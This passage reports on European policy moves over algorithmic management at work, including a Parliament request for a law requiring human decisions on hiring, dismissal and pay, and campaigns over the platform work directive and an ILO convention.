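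In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a broader law on algorithmic management, covering workers in general. It would require that a person always make decisions such as hiring, dismissal and changes in pay. The Parliament can request such a law but can't introduce it. The requirement would probably cover pay deductions for not wearing a hard hat, where national law allows them.

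Human Rights Watch says employers' groups in Europe have asked the European Commission to rewrite parts of the existing directive on platform work, and it urges the Commission to refuse. It also wants governments to ratify a convention on platform work that the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, adopted in June 2026.

These campaigns are mostly about workers' jobs and pay, and much less about whether software may clear a crew to enter a tank.
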